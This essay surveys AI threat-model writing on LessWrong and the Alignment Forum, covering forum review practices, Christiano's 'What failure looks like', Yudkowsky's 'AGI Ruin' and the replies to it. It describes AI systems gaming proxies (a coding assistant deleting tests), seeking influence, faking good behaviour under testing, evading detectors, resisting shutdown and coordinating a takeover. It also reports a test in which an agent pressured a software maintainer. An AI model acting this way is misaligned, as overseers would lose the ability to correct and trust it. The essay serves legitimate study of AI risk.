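# AI Threat-Model Essays and Failure Stories on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

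## What these essays are and where they are published

AI threat-model essays are long posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in which researchers and other writers describe how the development of advanced AI could end in disaster. In a typical scenario, a city hands its policing to AI systems trained to reduce reported crime. Reported crime falls, partly because the systems prevent crimes and partly because they find ways to stop people reporting them, and after some years nobody in city hall can tell how much of the fall is real. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, used the gap between reported and actual crime as an example in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that such gaps could open across a whole civilisation, until people could no longer steer it.

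Much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is published on these forums. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled a bibliography of arguments that AI poses an existential risk. Six of the nineteen entries link to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and one of those six is a comment on someone else's post. The bibliography also includes books from Oxford University Press and Viking.

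### Four forms

A *threat model* is an account of how AI development could lead to catastrophe, including the causes and the steps involved. LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)* page, which collects posts on the subject, uses a stricter standard from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Ideally, a threat model combines a development model, which explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), with a risk model, which explains how AGI then leads to an existential catastrophe. By the summer of 2026, the page held about a hundred posts, with scores ranging from minus 20 to 1,034 points. Not all of them meet Shah's standard, and one is about whether a prion disease of deer will spread to people.

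Writers have mostly used four forms, and many posts mix them. One is the conceptual threat model, in which the writer argues in general terms from stated assumptions, so readers who disagree can say which assumption they think is wrong. The most detailed example is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on AI takeover. She specifies how one company trains one model, then argues step by step that the model would probably end up seizing control.

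A *failure story* is a threat model told as a sequence of imagined events, as in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). The writer must decide what journalists, regulators and rival companies would be doing at each point, which an abstract argument can leave out, but the reader has to guess which details are essential to the argument.

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a numbered list of reasons to expect failure. Refuting one reason doesn't refute the others, so critics tend to answer such lists item by item. Dated scenarios assign events to years, and only this form lets readers check whether events happened when the writer said they would. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is an early example, and the most famous is *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with several others.

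### The basic terms

The essays share a small vocabulary. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A world where people live long, comfortable lives but can never again change what the machines around them do would count. Including loss of power in the definition matters because several of the best-known stories do not make clear whether anyone dies.

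*Misalignment* means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, as when a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests and the assistant deletes the tests. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, divides the problem into two parts. *Outer alignment* is the task of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. A video site fails at this if it trains its recommender to maximise hours watched when its viewers hoped to learn something. *Inner alignment* is the task of getting the trained system to pursue the training objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated a clear failure of inner alignment. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the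 coin, the agent mostly kept running to the right-hand end.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something people care about that is hard to measure, such as exam results for learning. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, a laboratory's best system might match a good engineer at the start of a month and surpass the entire scientific community by the end. A slow takeoff would take years, leaving time for wages, laws and armies to adjust.

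### How the two forums work

LessWrong is the older and more open of the two sites. Yudkowsky started it in 2009 as a community blog about how to reason well, and it is funded by donations. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators review each new user's first post or comment before it appears. According to the site's guide for newcomers, they are more likely to approve users who show a grasp of the site's fundamentals, chiefly the ideas in Yudkowsky's early essays.

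After that, moderators mostly sort posts rather than block them. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the front page is for posts that are relevant to the site's main interests, don't depend on recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. Everything else stays on the author's personal blog within the site, where fewer people see it. Each week the moderators also *curate* about three front-page posts, pinning them to the home page and emailing them to a mailing list. The list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half of them opened the email.

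The Alignment Forum is much harder to get into than LessWrong. It opened in October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which the EA Forum's entry on the subject dates to about 2015. According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the designers wanted newcomers to be able to take part and learn, and established researchers to have room to talk among themselves. They settled on two tiers that share one database. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it.

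The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* said the forum had 50 to 100 members in 2021 and that working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. Non-members can submit a post for review and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. The post goes up on LessWrong in the meantime, whether or not the forum accepts it. An independent board, mostly representatives of alignment organisations, oversees major decisions.

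In the same FAQ, the founders explained why they built a forum. They wrote that journals and conferences might once have served best, but that a young field that had not agreed on its methods would do better with immediate publication, ratings from many readers and texts that anyone can link to. They welcomed any thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab. The first users wanted new theoretical work more than threat-model essays. In a survey of 34 of them during the trial period, new theoretical work scored 4.4 out of 5 and informal discussion of core questions about advanced AI scored 3.3, which meant wanting such a post about once a month. Yet *What failure looks like* was the first title in the FAQ's list of the most upvoted posts.

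*Karma* is the weighted vote score of a post or comment. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so a post's score usually exceeds its number of voters. Each forum keeps its own tally. LessWrong's moderators ask people to upvote what they want to see more of, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that voters think a post is true. Comments have had a separate agree/disagree vote since 2022. Yudkowsky's list of lethalities has the highest score in the threat-model collection, with 1,034 points and 716 comments. *What failure looks like* has 471 points and 56 comments, and Cotra's essay has 388 points and 95 comments. These scores are hard to compare because the site has grown. Users wrote about 1,500 posts in 2018 and 4,826 in 2024.

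Comments appear publicly beneath the post, often within the hour, and some of the most important objections to these essays exist only there. Authors with 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban particular users from replying, though the site keeps a public log of deletions and bans. Authors can also edit a post years after publishing it, so an old comment may refer to text that has since been removed. Many authors flag their changes, but this is only a custom.

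### The LessWrong Review

In the LessWrong Review, users reassess and vote on posts that are at least a year old. LessWrong compares the process to peer review. It takes about two months each winter. Users first cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. Over the next month, anyone may write a review, which is a special comment on whether the post still affects the reviewer's thinking, whether its claims have held up, and what later work has overturned. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote, which LessWrong restricted in the 2023 round to people whose accounts were created before the year under review.

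Each voter has 500 points to divide among their votes, and stronger votes use disproportionately more. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Eleven votes at strength 9 use nearly all 500 points. The organisers then weight each ballot by the voter's standing on the site, so long-established users count for more here too.

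RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, argued for the Review in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), though he described himself as one of the team's doubters about it. Most of what people discuss on LessWrong lacks the proofs of mathematics or the repeatable experiments of physics, and he thought it unclear how much even the machine-learning experiments reveal about whether AI will kill everyone. He concluded that somebody has to go back, once the excitement has faded, and check whether the popular posts still make sense.

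LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024. Of those, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 made the final selection, about 1% of the year's posts. In total, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

Readers criticised the design when RobertM announced that round. One complained that a process for picking the best posts includes no attempt to refute anything, and proposed an "anti-review" for well-loved posts that turned out to be false. Another pointed out a perverse incentive, since a post needs a review to reach the final vote and a critic who writes the first one helps it advance. The organisers display critical reviews beside the winners once those reviews reach 10 karma, which is a real safeguard but depends on someone writing a critical review.

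### How this differs from conference review

Papers submitted to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, must meet a deadline and a page limit, and usually have the authors' names removed. Forum authors can publish on any day and at any length (LessWrong lists Cotra's essay as a 75-minute read), under a name or pseudonym that regular readers know.

Conference organisers assign several researchers to read and score each paper, whether or not the topic interests them. Forum posts are criticised only by people who choose to read them, so the person best placed to find an error may never see the post. After conference authors answer their reviewers, a senior reviewer weighs the exchange, and the organisers reject most submissions. A forum post is already public when the argument starts, and it stays up even if its author loses. The author can also keep editing it, whereas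 a conference fixes the accepted text in its proceedings.

An advantage of the forums over conferences is that they can review a post long after it is published. Conferences rarely return to a paper they have accepted, so their reviewers have to judge claims about the future at submission. LessWrong reviewed its 2019 posts at the end of 2020, with a year of hindsight. But the essays that matter most have had few formal reviews. *AGI Ruin* has three, *What failure looks like* has two and Cotra's essay has one, while a conference paper ordinarily gets three or more before publication. Most of the scrutiny these essays received came from comment threads.

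### Before 2019

The arguments are older than the forums' versions of them, and the early statements appeared in ordinary academic publications. Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky mainly objected that people imagine an AI as a sort of person, friendly or hostile, when a powerful system might simply have a use for their atoms. He separated technical failure, where the system does not do what its builders meant, from philosophical failure, where they meant the wrong thing. This was a rough precursor of the distinction between inner and outer alignment. He also thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. To show how an AI could act on the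 world, he included a short failure story in which it works out how proteins fold, orders DNA from laboratories by email, and gets an unwitting person to mix the results into the first parts of a new technology.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the position its standard form. He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not have humane goals. He also argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing that goal. A system with such a goal would do best to cooperate while it was weak and turn against people once it was strong enough to win. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, and it meant that good behaviour under testing would prove little. He thought a fast or moderately fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and that a fast one could give the leading project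 a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world.

Together, these works suggest a single system that suddenly becomes powerful and overpowers everyone at once. The economist Robin Hanson had objected to that picture in a long 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms trading tools and ideas, which would keep any one project from getting far ahead of the rest of the world. Later essayists disagreed about this. Yudkowsky kept the sudden, decisive system at the centre of his 2022 list. Cotra kept the takeover but derived it from the way companies already trained their models. In 2019, Christiano described a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump nor a single culprit. In his account, AI systems are spread throughout the economy and appear to work well for a long time.

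## "What failure looks like" (2019): measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

Christiano published the essay in March 2019, while he was working at OpenAI. He told two stories of how failure might happen, since he thought it would probably not look like the stock image of AI catastrophe, a sudden takeover by one malicious system. In Part I, which he called "going out with a whimper," people hand more and more decisions to systems that are good at hitting measurable targets, and slowly lose the ability to steer society's direction. In Part II, which he called "going out with a bang," some of the systems turn out to be seeking power, and human control ends abruptly.

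Both parts of *What failure looks like* assume that people have failed to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its makers want. They also assume that AI is already widely used before the failure, which Christiano thought less likely the faster AI improved. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stock image of AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory. He added that none of his concerns was new.

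### Part I: getting what can be measured

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's reactions and use it to find the best approach. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't quickly measure whether he chose well, so they have to understand why some advice is good. Christiano gave several similar pairs, including reported life satisfaction and living a good life, or wealth on paper and real control over resources.

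Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to help far more with persuading people than with advising them. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and he expected AI to push them further in that direction. People can now shape where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. He argued that this power would shrink as reasoning honed by trial and error outperformed human reasoning, until easily measured goals determined society's direction.

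People would try to keep control by choosing proxies for what they care about. Companies would serve consumers as measured by profit, but would eventually make that profit mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable firms, but when they tried to use the money to change something, their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. Police forces would cut complaints by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Legislators would pass laws that seemed to solve problems, while the public's ability to perceive the problems decayed.

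People have coped with bad measures for a long time, so much of the argument depends on why they would stop being able to. If a government rewards hospitals for short waiting lists and the hospitals respond by keeping patients off them, the government can change the rule. Christiano accepted that such repairs would work for a while, but he thought the system would become too complicated for unaided human reasoning to repair. People would then hand the repairs over to trial and error too, and the repairers would also be pursuing a measurable target. Eventually, any large attempt at reform would have to overcome millions of optimisers, each pursuing something simple.

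Christiano doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Populist movements might sense the problem but push in no useful direction. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for some time, and because it would be fair to ask whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

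### When do proxies come apart?

A small calculation, which is not in the essay, helps make precise the claim that proxies diverge from what people want. Suppose someone has to choose one of *n* options. Each option has a true value *V*, which the chooser cannot see, and a proxy score *P* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is error. *V* and *E* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so an option picked at random is worth 0 on average. The chooser takes the option with the highest score.

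Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so an option's expected true value is half its score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2. If *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, the winning score averages √2 × *m*(*n*), and the winner's true value averages half of that, or *m*(*n*)/√2. This average is about 1.09 for ten options, where *m* is about 1.54, and about 2.29 for a thousand, where *m* is about 3.24.

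The winning score in the larger search averages 4.58, twice the chosen option's actual value. The gap between score and value has more than doubled since the search over ten options, but the value of the chosen option has more than doubled too. A proxy can become an increasingly misleading measure of how things are going while remaining a perfectly good guide to which option to pick.

That changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are fairly common. The table adds a case where the error follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean.

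| Number of options | True value if there were no error | True value with normal error | True value with Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | about 0.006 |

When errors follow a Cauchy distribution, choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand options is barely better than choosing one at random. The largest of the thousand errors is typically in the hundreds, while true values seldom exceed 3. The highest-scoring option is therefore one with an extreme error, and its true value could be almost anything.

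So the failure in Part I requires both hard optimisation of an imperfect measure and options that score extremely well for reasons unrelated to their value. Christiano's late-stage examples all involve such options. For example, a policing system can bring complaints to zero by frightening people out of complaining, without preventing any crime. His argument should therefore hold best where a capable system can tamper with the measure, as with surveys, complaint counts and company accounts. It is weaker for measures that are hard to fake, such as whether a bridge is still standing after fifty years.

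When people patch a proxy, they rule out the absurd options that score highest, which cuts off the tail. Searching is beneficial again as long as they can do this, so much of Part I depends on the claim that correction will become too hard. Even in the Cauchy case, the gain only falls to zero, which is not a catastrophe. People end up worse off only if the high-scoring options do harm, as extortion does, and the damage is permanent only if people lose the power to choose again.

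### Part II: systems that seek influence

Training a model means adjusting its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, and keeping whatever scores well. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano worried that training would eventually search over policies that understood the world in detail, and that some of these would be influence-seeking, meaning they would try to gain and keep power because power serves many different goals. These policies would score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence.

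Four years later, one reader suspected that this was circular. Another replied with the example of a policy whose goal is to have many paperclips in the distant future. A competent policy with this goal could work out that it needs good training scores to achieve it, and then get them. Training would favour the policy because training acts only on the score, whatever the reason behind it.

Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies, and gave a reason on each side. Power would be useful for a wide variety of goals, while few goals match the intended one, so influence-seeking policies might be more common than policies that pursue the intended goal. On the other hand, training changes successful policies a little at a time, so a policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking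 to raise its score. But he thought policies would eventually become that sophisticated, and if one did so while its understanding of the goal was still imperfect, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score as effectively as a slightly better understanding.

Christiano thought influence-seeking was "very plausible" by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time, even if developers made a determined effort to prevent it. The variety of possible goals isn't enough to support that conclusion, because training does not pick policies at random. It matters more whether an improving model firmly adopts the intended goal before it can see that pretending to have that goal would work, and nobody in 2019 had evidence on that.

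Testing might not help. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then any system that seeks influence does best by seeming that way, and a careless test can make matters worse. Christiano compared efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, and argued that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is trying to suppress. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, other AI systems have to do the suppressing, and their training could also favour influence-seeking.

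Christiano did not think any of this depended on the details of neural networks. A whole economy might select for influence-seeking, and so might engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it performs better. Avoiding tuning a system as a whole against a final result might help, because people would then understand more of its parts.

In the story, influence-seeking systems are useful in the early years, selling good services and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People understand the danger in general terms, but they can't tell how large it is, and reducing it is expensive. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify the cost.

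In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so much on AI that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A system that used to gain influence by behaving well may then gain more by securing its position after a collapse. Christiano expected the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption spreads, other systems meet conditions unlike any in their training, and frightened people make things worse. Afterward, the world would still contain powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably could not remove.

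He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that no person or machine carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but their response relies on the same automated institutions.

Christiano conceded that any precise picture of catastrophe would be unlikely. That makes it harder to quibble with the essay's plot, but it also makes Part II hard to check. One reader who returned to it for examples of influence-seeking systems found it very vague. The reader asked whether the AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one, and came away less convinced of the scenario.

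### Objections in the comments

The longest argument was about robot armies. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written on AI risk, thought Christiano's wording misled people into imagining a catastrophe without a military takeover. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews that presented the first scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction, and took "influence" in the second to mean the power to persuade. Christiano agreed that the article had misread the second scenario. He said "influence" was probably giving people the wrong idea, since control of the military was a central example of what he meant, and that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement.

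Christiano defended Part I, where the only problem is specifying goals. He thought developers could probably build systems that actually avoided killing people, for instance by rewarding actions predicted to lead to videos that human raters would find acceptable. When things had gone wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for people to understand. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had written elsewhere about how such a system might tamper with the camera.

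In a reply that helps explain the whole essay, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If most futures go well, the most likely failures are narrow ones, in which people have already avoided the crudest mistakes, while someone who expects to fail by a wide margin will picture cruder disasters. Shulman doubted that a partial failure would last, since people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI, and people who could no longer reverse course would go on to lose nearly everything.

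Christiano conceded a good deal about timing, accepting that a robot takeover would follow soon after the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year. He called the line about humanity spreading through the stars, with its present values as one weak force among many, the most misleading in the essay. He had focused on the slow phase because it was the last point at which anyone could have acted. He may therefore have imagined the "whimper" as quite short, though many readers remember it as a gradual decline.

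Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked why influence-seeking systems would want a collapse. He argued that those with the most influence have the most to lose, so they should police one another. By analogy, he said, the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but this is very unlikely without strong coordination. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime forum contributor, replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many commanders broke away without an elaborate agreement. He thought most leaders today hold back because they can't see what they would gain. Ngo remained unsure. Coordination seemed difficult to him if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

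Christiano gave a fuller answer in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), comparing the situation to a human revolt. While takeover is impossible, every system does best by behaving, since the others would defeat a lone rebel. If the systems could win together, rebelling makes sense for each one if and only if the rest will join in. A war or other shock could set off a revolt, as could a few early defectors whose success encourages others. He added that punishing small failures might backfire. A system penalised for damaging a server might learn not to misbehave, or to misbehave only on a scale too big for people to correct. Christiano put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent, and expected experiments to give clear evidence beforehand if the problem was real.

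That reply makes the mechanism much clearer than it was in 2019. The mechanism still requires many systems to share the same flaw, which is more likely if a few companies train most of the world's models in similar ways.

Several readers asked what AI adds, since organisations have always chased what they can measure and ambitious people have always sought power, usually within limits. One commenter argued that these problems were perennial and that advanced AI might make them better or worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, went further and asked whether the essay described the present. Christiano answered that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, and that he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He granted that advanced AI would not necessarily be best at easily measured goals.

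Another reader expected Part I to be solved by default, because people would use powerful AI to improve their own reasoning. This challenge seems more serious, since the essay describes human understanding as barely improving while everything around it speeds up. A tool that honestly explained a police force's figures would let people rule out the fake winners again. But people would again depend on measurement to tell an honest tool from a merely persuasive one.

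Wei Dai's main complaint was that a vivid story about one route to AI disaster could leave readers thinking it was the only one. He mentioned other routes, such as AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, and AI-run economies with far greater advantages of scale. Christiano replied that he had only meant to describe what happens if intent alignment fails. Dai had missed the sentence where Christiano wrote this, partly because of a formatting bug on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

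### Later readings and the Review

In July 2020 Ben Pace of the LessWrong team published a summary that cut the essay to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth. He renamed the two parts "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action". Readers objected that the second label suggested hostile humans or machines that hate people, while Christiano had described systems that developers trained by accident and that would have other uses for the world's resources. They preferred Christiano's own term, "influence-seeking".

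The systems in Part I are capable agents, like those in Part II. A simple video recommender could not capture a regulator or manipulate an investor's view of the world for years. Many people had nonetheless taken Part I to be about *narrow* AI, which does one kind of task, or *non-agentic* AI, which doesn't plan and act towards goals, and thought only Part II was about dangerous machines. A comment beneath the summary corrected this misreading, stating the conclusion of a discussion between Ngo and Christiano under another post.

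Christiano later connected the two parts more closely, saying that he regarded catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking was the main way such a failure would become permanent. Power-seeking explains why people can't change bad proxies that give them things they don't want, which the calculation above left out. A hint of this connection appears in *What failure looks like*, where Christiano wrote that no clean line separates a system whose proxy has broken down from one that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

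LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, predicting that people would use it as a reference for quite a while. In the Review of 2019 posts, voters chose it as one of the year's best. Reviewers mostly praised the idea but regretted the lack of detail. One valued it for showing how Yudkowsky's concerns might play out after a slow takeoff, and described Part II as Bostrom's treacherous turn happening piecemeal across society. Another doubted that systems of such different abilities could coordinate well enough for that, and wanted a link to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

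The argument over what the essay had shown went on for years. A February 2024 post claimed in its title that "What Failure Looks Like" was not an existential risk and that alignment was not the solution.

### Christiano in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI nonprofit. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and that this could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. This had long seemed possible in theory, and he thought recent incidents suggested that the risk was more than theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, which he described as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

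Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists three evenings, from 9 to 11 November, on alignment, oversight and governance. He told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) for Forbes Australia. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

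The coin-flip estimate assumes full-speed development, while the 15% allows for governments or companies slowing down, so the two don't contradict each other. Even so, Christiano's estimates seem to have risen during the autumn. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026) asked about the risk over the next year alone, and Christiano answered that it looked more like 10% than 1%.

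Much of this recalls Part II. According to Field, Christiano described a safety test in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then used a fake persona to pressure the software's maintainer. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported Christiano's warning that models can tell when people are testing them and change their behaviour, which is the old problem of AI systems seeming nice. He also said that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. In 2019 he had expected many people to sympathise with the AI systems.

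Christiano's view has changed most on pace. The essay imagined years of wide deployment and slowly failing institutions, though it said that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stock image of AI catastrophe. By 2026 he was describing AI that automates its own research and might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. The slow decline of Part I, which seemed the more original half in 2019, has little time to happen in the future he now thinks most pressing. Its measurement problem remains, but in training, where developers reward models for scoring well and hope that this is the same as helping.

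Christiano also feared in 2019 that people might get no medium-sized warnings, but by his own account they have now had some. Wells quoted him as saying that the past three to six months had brought roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something really bad. He proposed slowing down immediately and stopping the training of bigger, smarter models until better safeguards exist. According to Gibbs, he said the main obstacle was competition, because each developer reasons that if it stops, someone else will carry on.

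## "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) and the replies to it

Yudkowsky published the list in June 2022, after several failed attempts to write a better one. He explained in the preamble that people had different reasons for thinking humanity would survive AGI, and each wanted their own reason addressed first, so no order suited everyone. He settled for what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing.

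The list has 43 numbered entries. Section A (1 to 9) argues that somebody has to solve the full alignment problem, rather than an easier version, and get it right the first time. Section B (10 to 36), the technical core, covers the move from training in safe conditions to use in dangerous ones, the gap between a training objective and the goals a system ends up with, the limits of looking inside the system, and a few schemes that Yudkowsky thought hopeless. Section C (37 to 43) is about AI safety researchers and their prospects.

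Yudkowsky would have accepted an AGI that could carry out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This was a lower standard than many readers assumed, since it required neither proof of safety nor a perfect match with human values. He also thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He was pessimistic because they would have to do it without the textbook, against a deadline, and with only one attempt.

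### The argument in seven premises

Yudkowsky took Bostrom's claims about intelligence and goals for granted, and told readers who doubted them to start with a different introduction. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI can go far beyond human ability, and a system that does so could kill everyone, starting from little more than an internet connection (entries 1 and 2).
2. Many groups will eventually be able to build such a system. A cautious group that builds only something weak and safe does not stop the others, so somebody has to use a powerful AGI to stop them (4 to 9).
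3. The first serious failure at that level kills everyone, so people must succeed on the "first critical try" (3).
4. Developers can train safely only while their systems are too weak to kill them. Whatever makes a system safe must therefore survive a large change in its abilities and circumstances (10 to 15).
5. Training a system hard on an objective does not make it want that objective, and its abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does (16 to 24).
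6. People cannot make up for this by reading the system's internals, checking its plans or setting AIs to watch one another (25 to 36).
7. The field is not on course to solve these problems in time (37 to 43).

Yudkowsky concluded that AGI built on anything like the present path would almost certainly kill everyone.

He supported the first premise with a new version of his 2008 story about an AI that orders DNA by email. In this version, the resulting machines copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In the second premise he introduced the *pivotal act*, a single action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this, and meant it to show roughly how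 powerful the AI would have to be.

The fifth premise rests partly on the argument that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but can leave a wrong goal in place, because a system with that goal can still score perfectly throughout training. For the sixth, Yudkowsky wrote that penalising a model whenever a detector finds it planning something bad partly reduces its bad plans and partly makes them harder to detect.

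Many entries mix argument with comparison, but sorting them by their main support gives 30 arguments, 6 analogies and 7 judgements about people.

| Part of the list | Arguments | Analogies | Judgements about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: why the problem is lethal | 2–9 | 1 (a Go program) | none |
| B.1: from safe training to dangerous use | 10–14 | 15 (human evolution) | none |
| B.2: outer and inner alignment | 17–20, 23, 24 | 16, 21, 22 (human evolution) | none |
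| B.3: seeing inside the system | 25–33 | none | none |
| B.4: other schemes | 34, 35 | 36 (showing an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century) | none |
| C: the state of the field | none | none | 37–43 |

The arguments vary in quality. Yudkowsky's point in entry 10, that nobody can train a system by letting it kill people and then penalizing it, is hard to dispute, but his claim in entry 33 that an AI's thoughts will be utterly alien is little more than an assertion. Even the good arguments mostly show that a safety method isn't guaranteed to work. To argue that these methods will fail, rather than that they might, Yudkowsky relied heavily on evolution, which is why so much of the later dispute was about biology.

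### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied on 19 June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He stated most of the disagreements without argument. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also accepted much of the fifth premise, writing that training a system to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward, and repeating his 2019 point that influence-seeking systems would score well too.

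Christiano's first objection was to how Yudkowsky used the third premise. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can't learn much about it beforehand, and said Yudkowsky conflated the two claims. He thought researchers could build toy versions of the failures and see which remedies work. He worried that nothing forces them to, because a company can build valuable products without solving alignment. He considered the scientific problem fairly ordinary but the institutional problem much worse than usual.

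Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most precisely about deception. Yudkowsky reasoned in entry 13 that faking good behaviour is one of many problems that appear as systems grow more capable. If it appears about midway through the sequence, around half of the problems will appear after systems have started hiding things. Christiano answered that this hardly changes the odds, because people who fail to solve deception lose anyway, and people who solve it can then study the remaining problems without systems hiding them. His argument assumes that people can tell whether they have solved deception. A fix that taught models to deceive more subtly would look like a success, and Yudkowsky had warned that training against a detector could have this effect.

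On the fourth premise, Christiano saw no need for a leap from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training as ability gradually rises. He also expected early AI to manage major technological projects by combining many small tasks, each with quick feedback, so nobody would have to train directly on "build nanotechnology". This is a good answer where ability is concerned, but it is weaker against entry 14, which is about a change in opportunity. Even if a system improves gradually, there may be a first occasion on which it could defeat its makers, and training before then can only simulate the choice of whether to do so.

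Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how hard it is to check an AI's work. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, recognising a good idea is far easier than having one, so people could vet alignment research that an AI proposed. They could also train AIs to find compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, which relies on training rather than on the critics' goodwill. Still, a proof or a chip design can be checked fairly quickly. Christiano's footnote to the reply mentions bad actions whose consequences people could not recognise for many years, by which time the world might be too complicated to judge.

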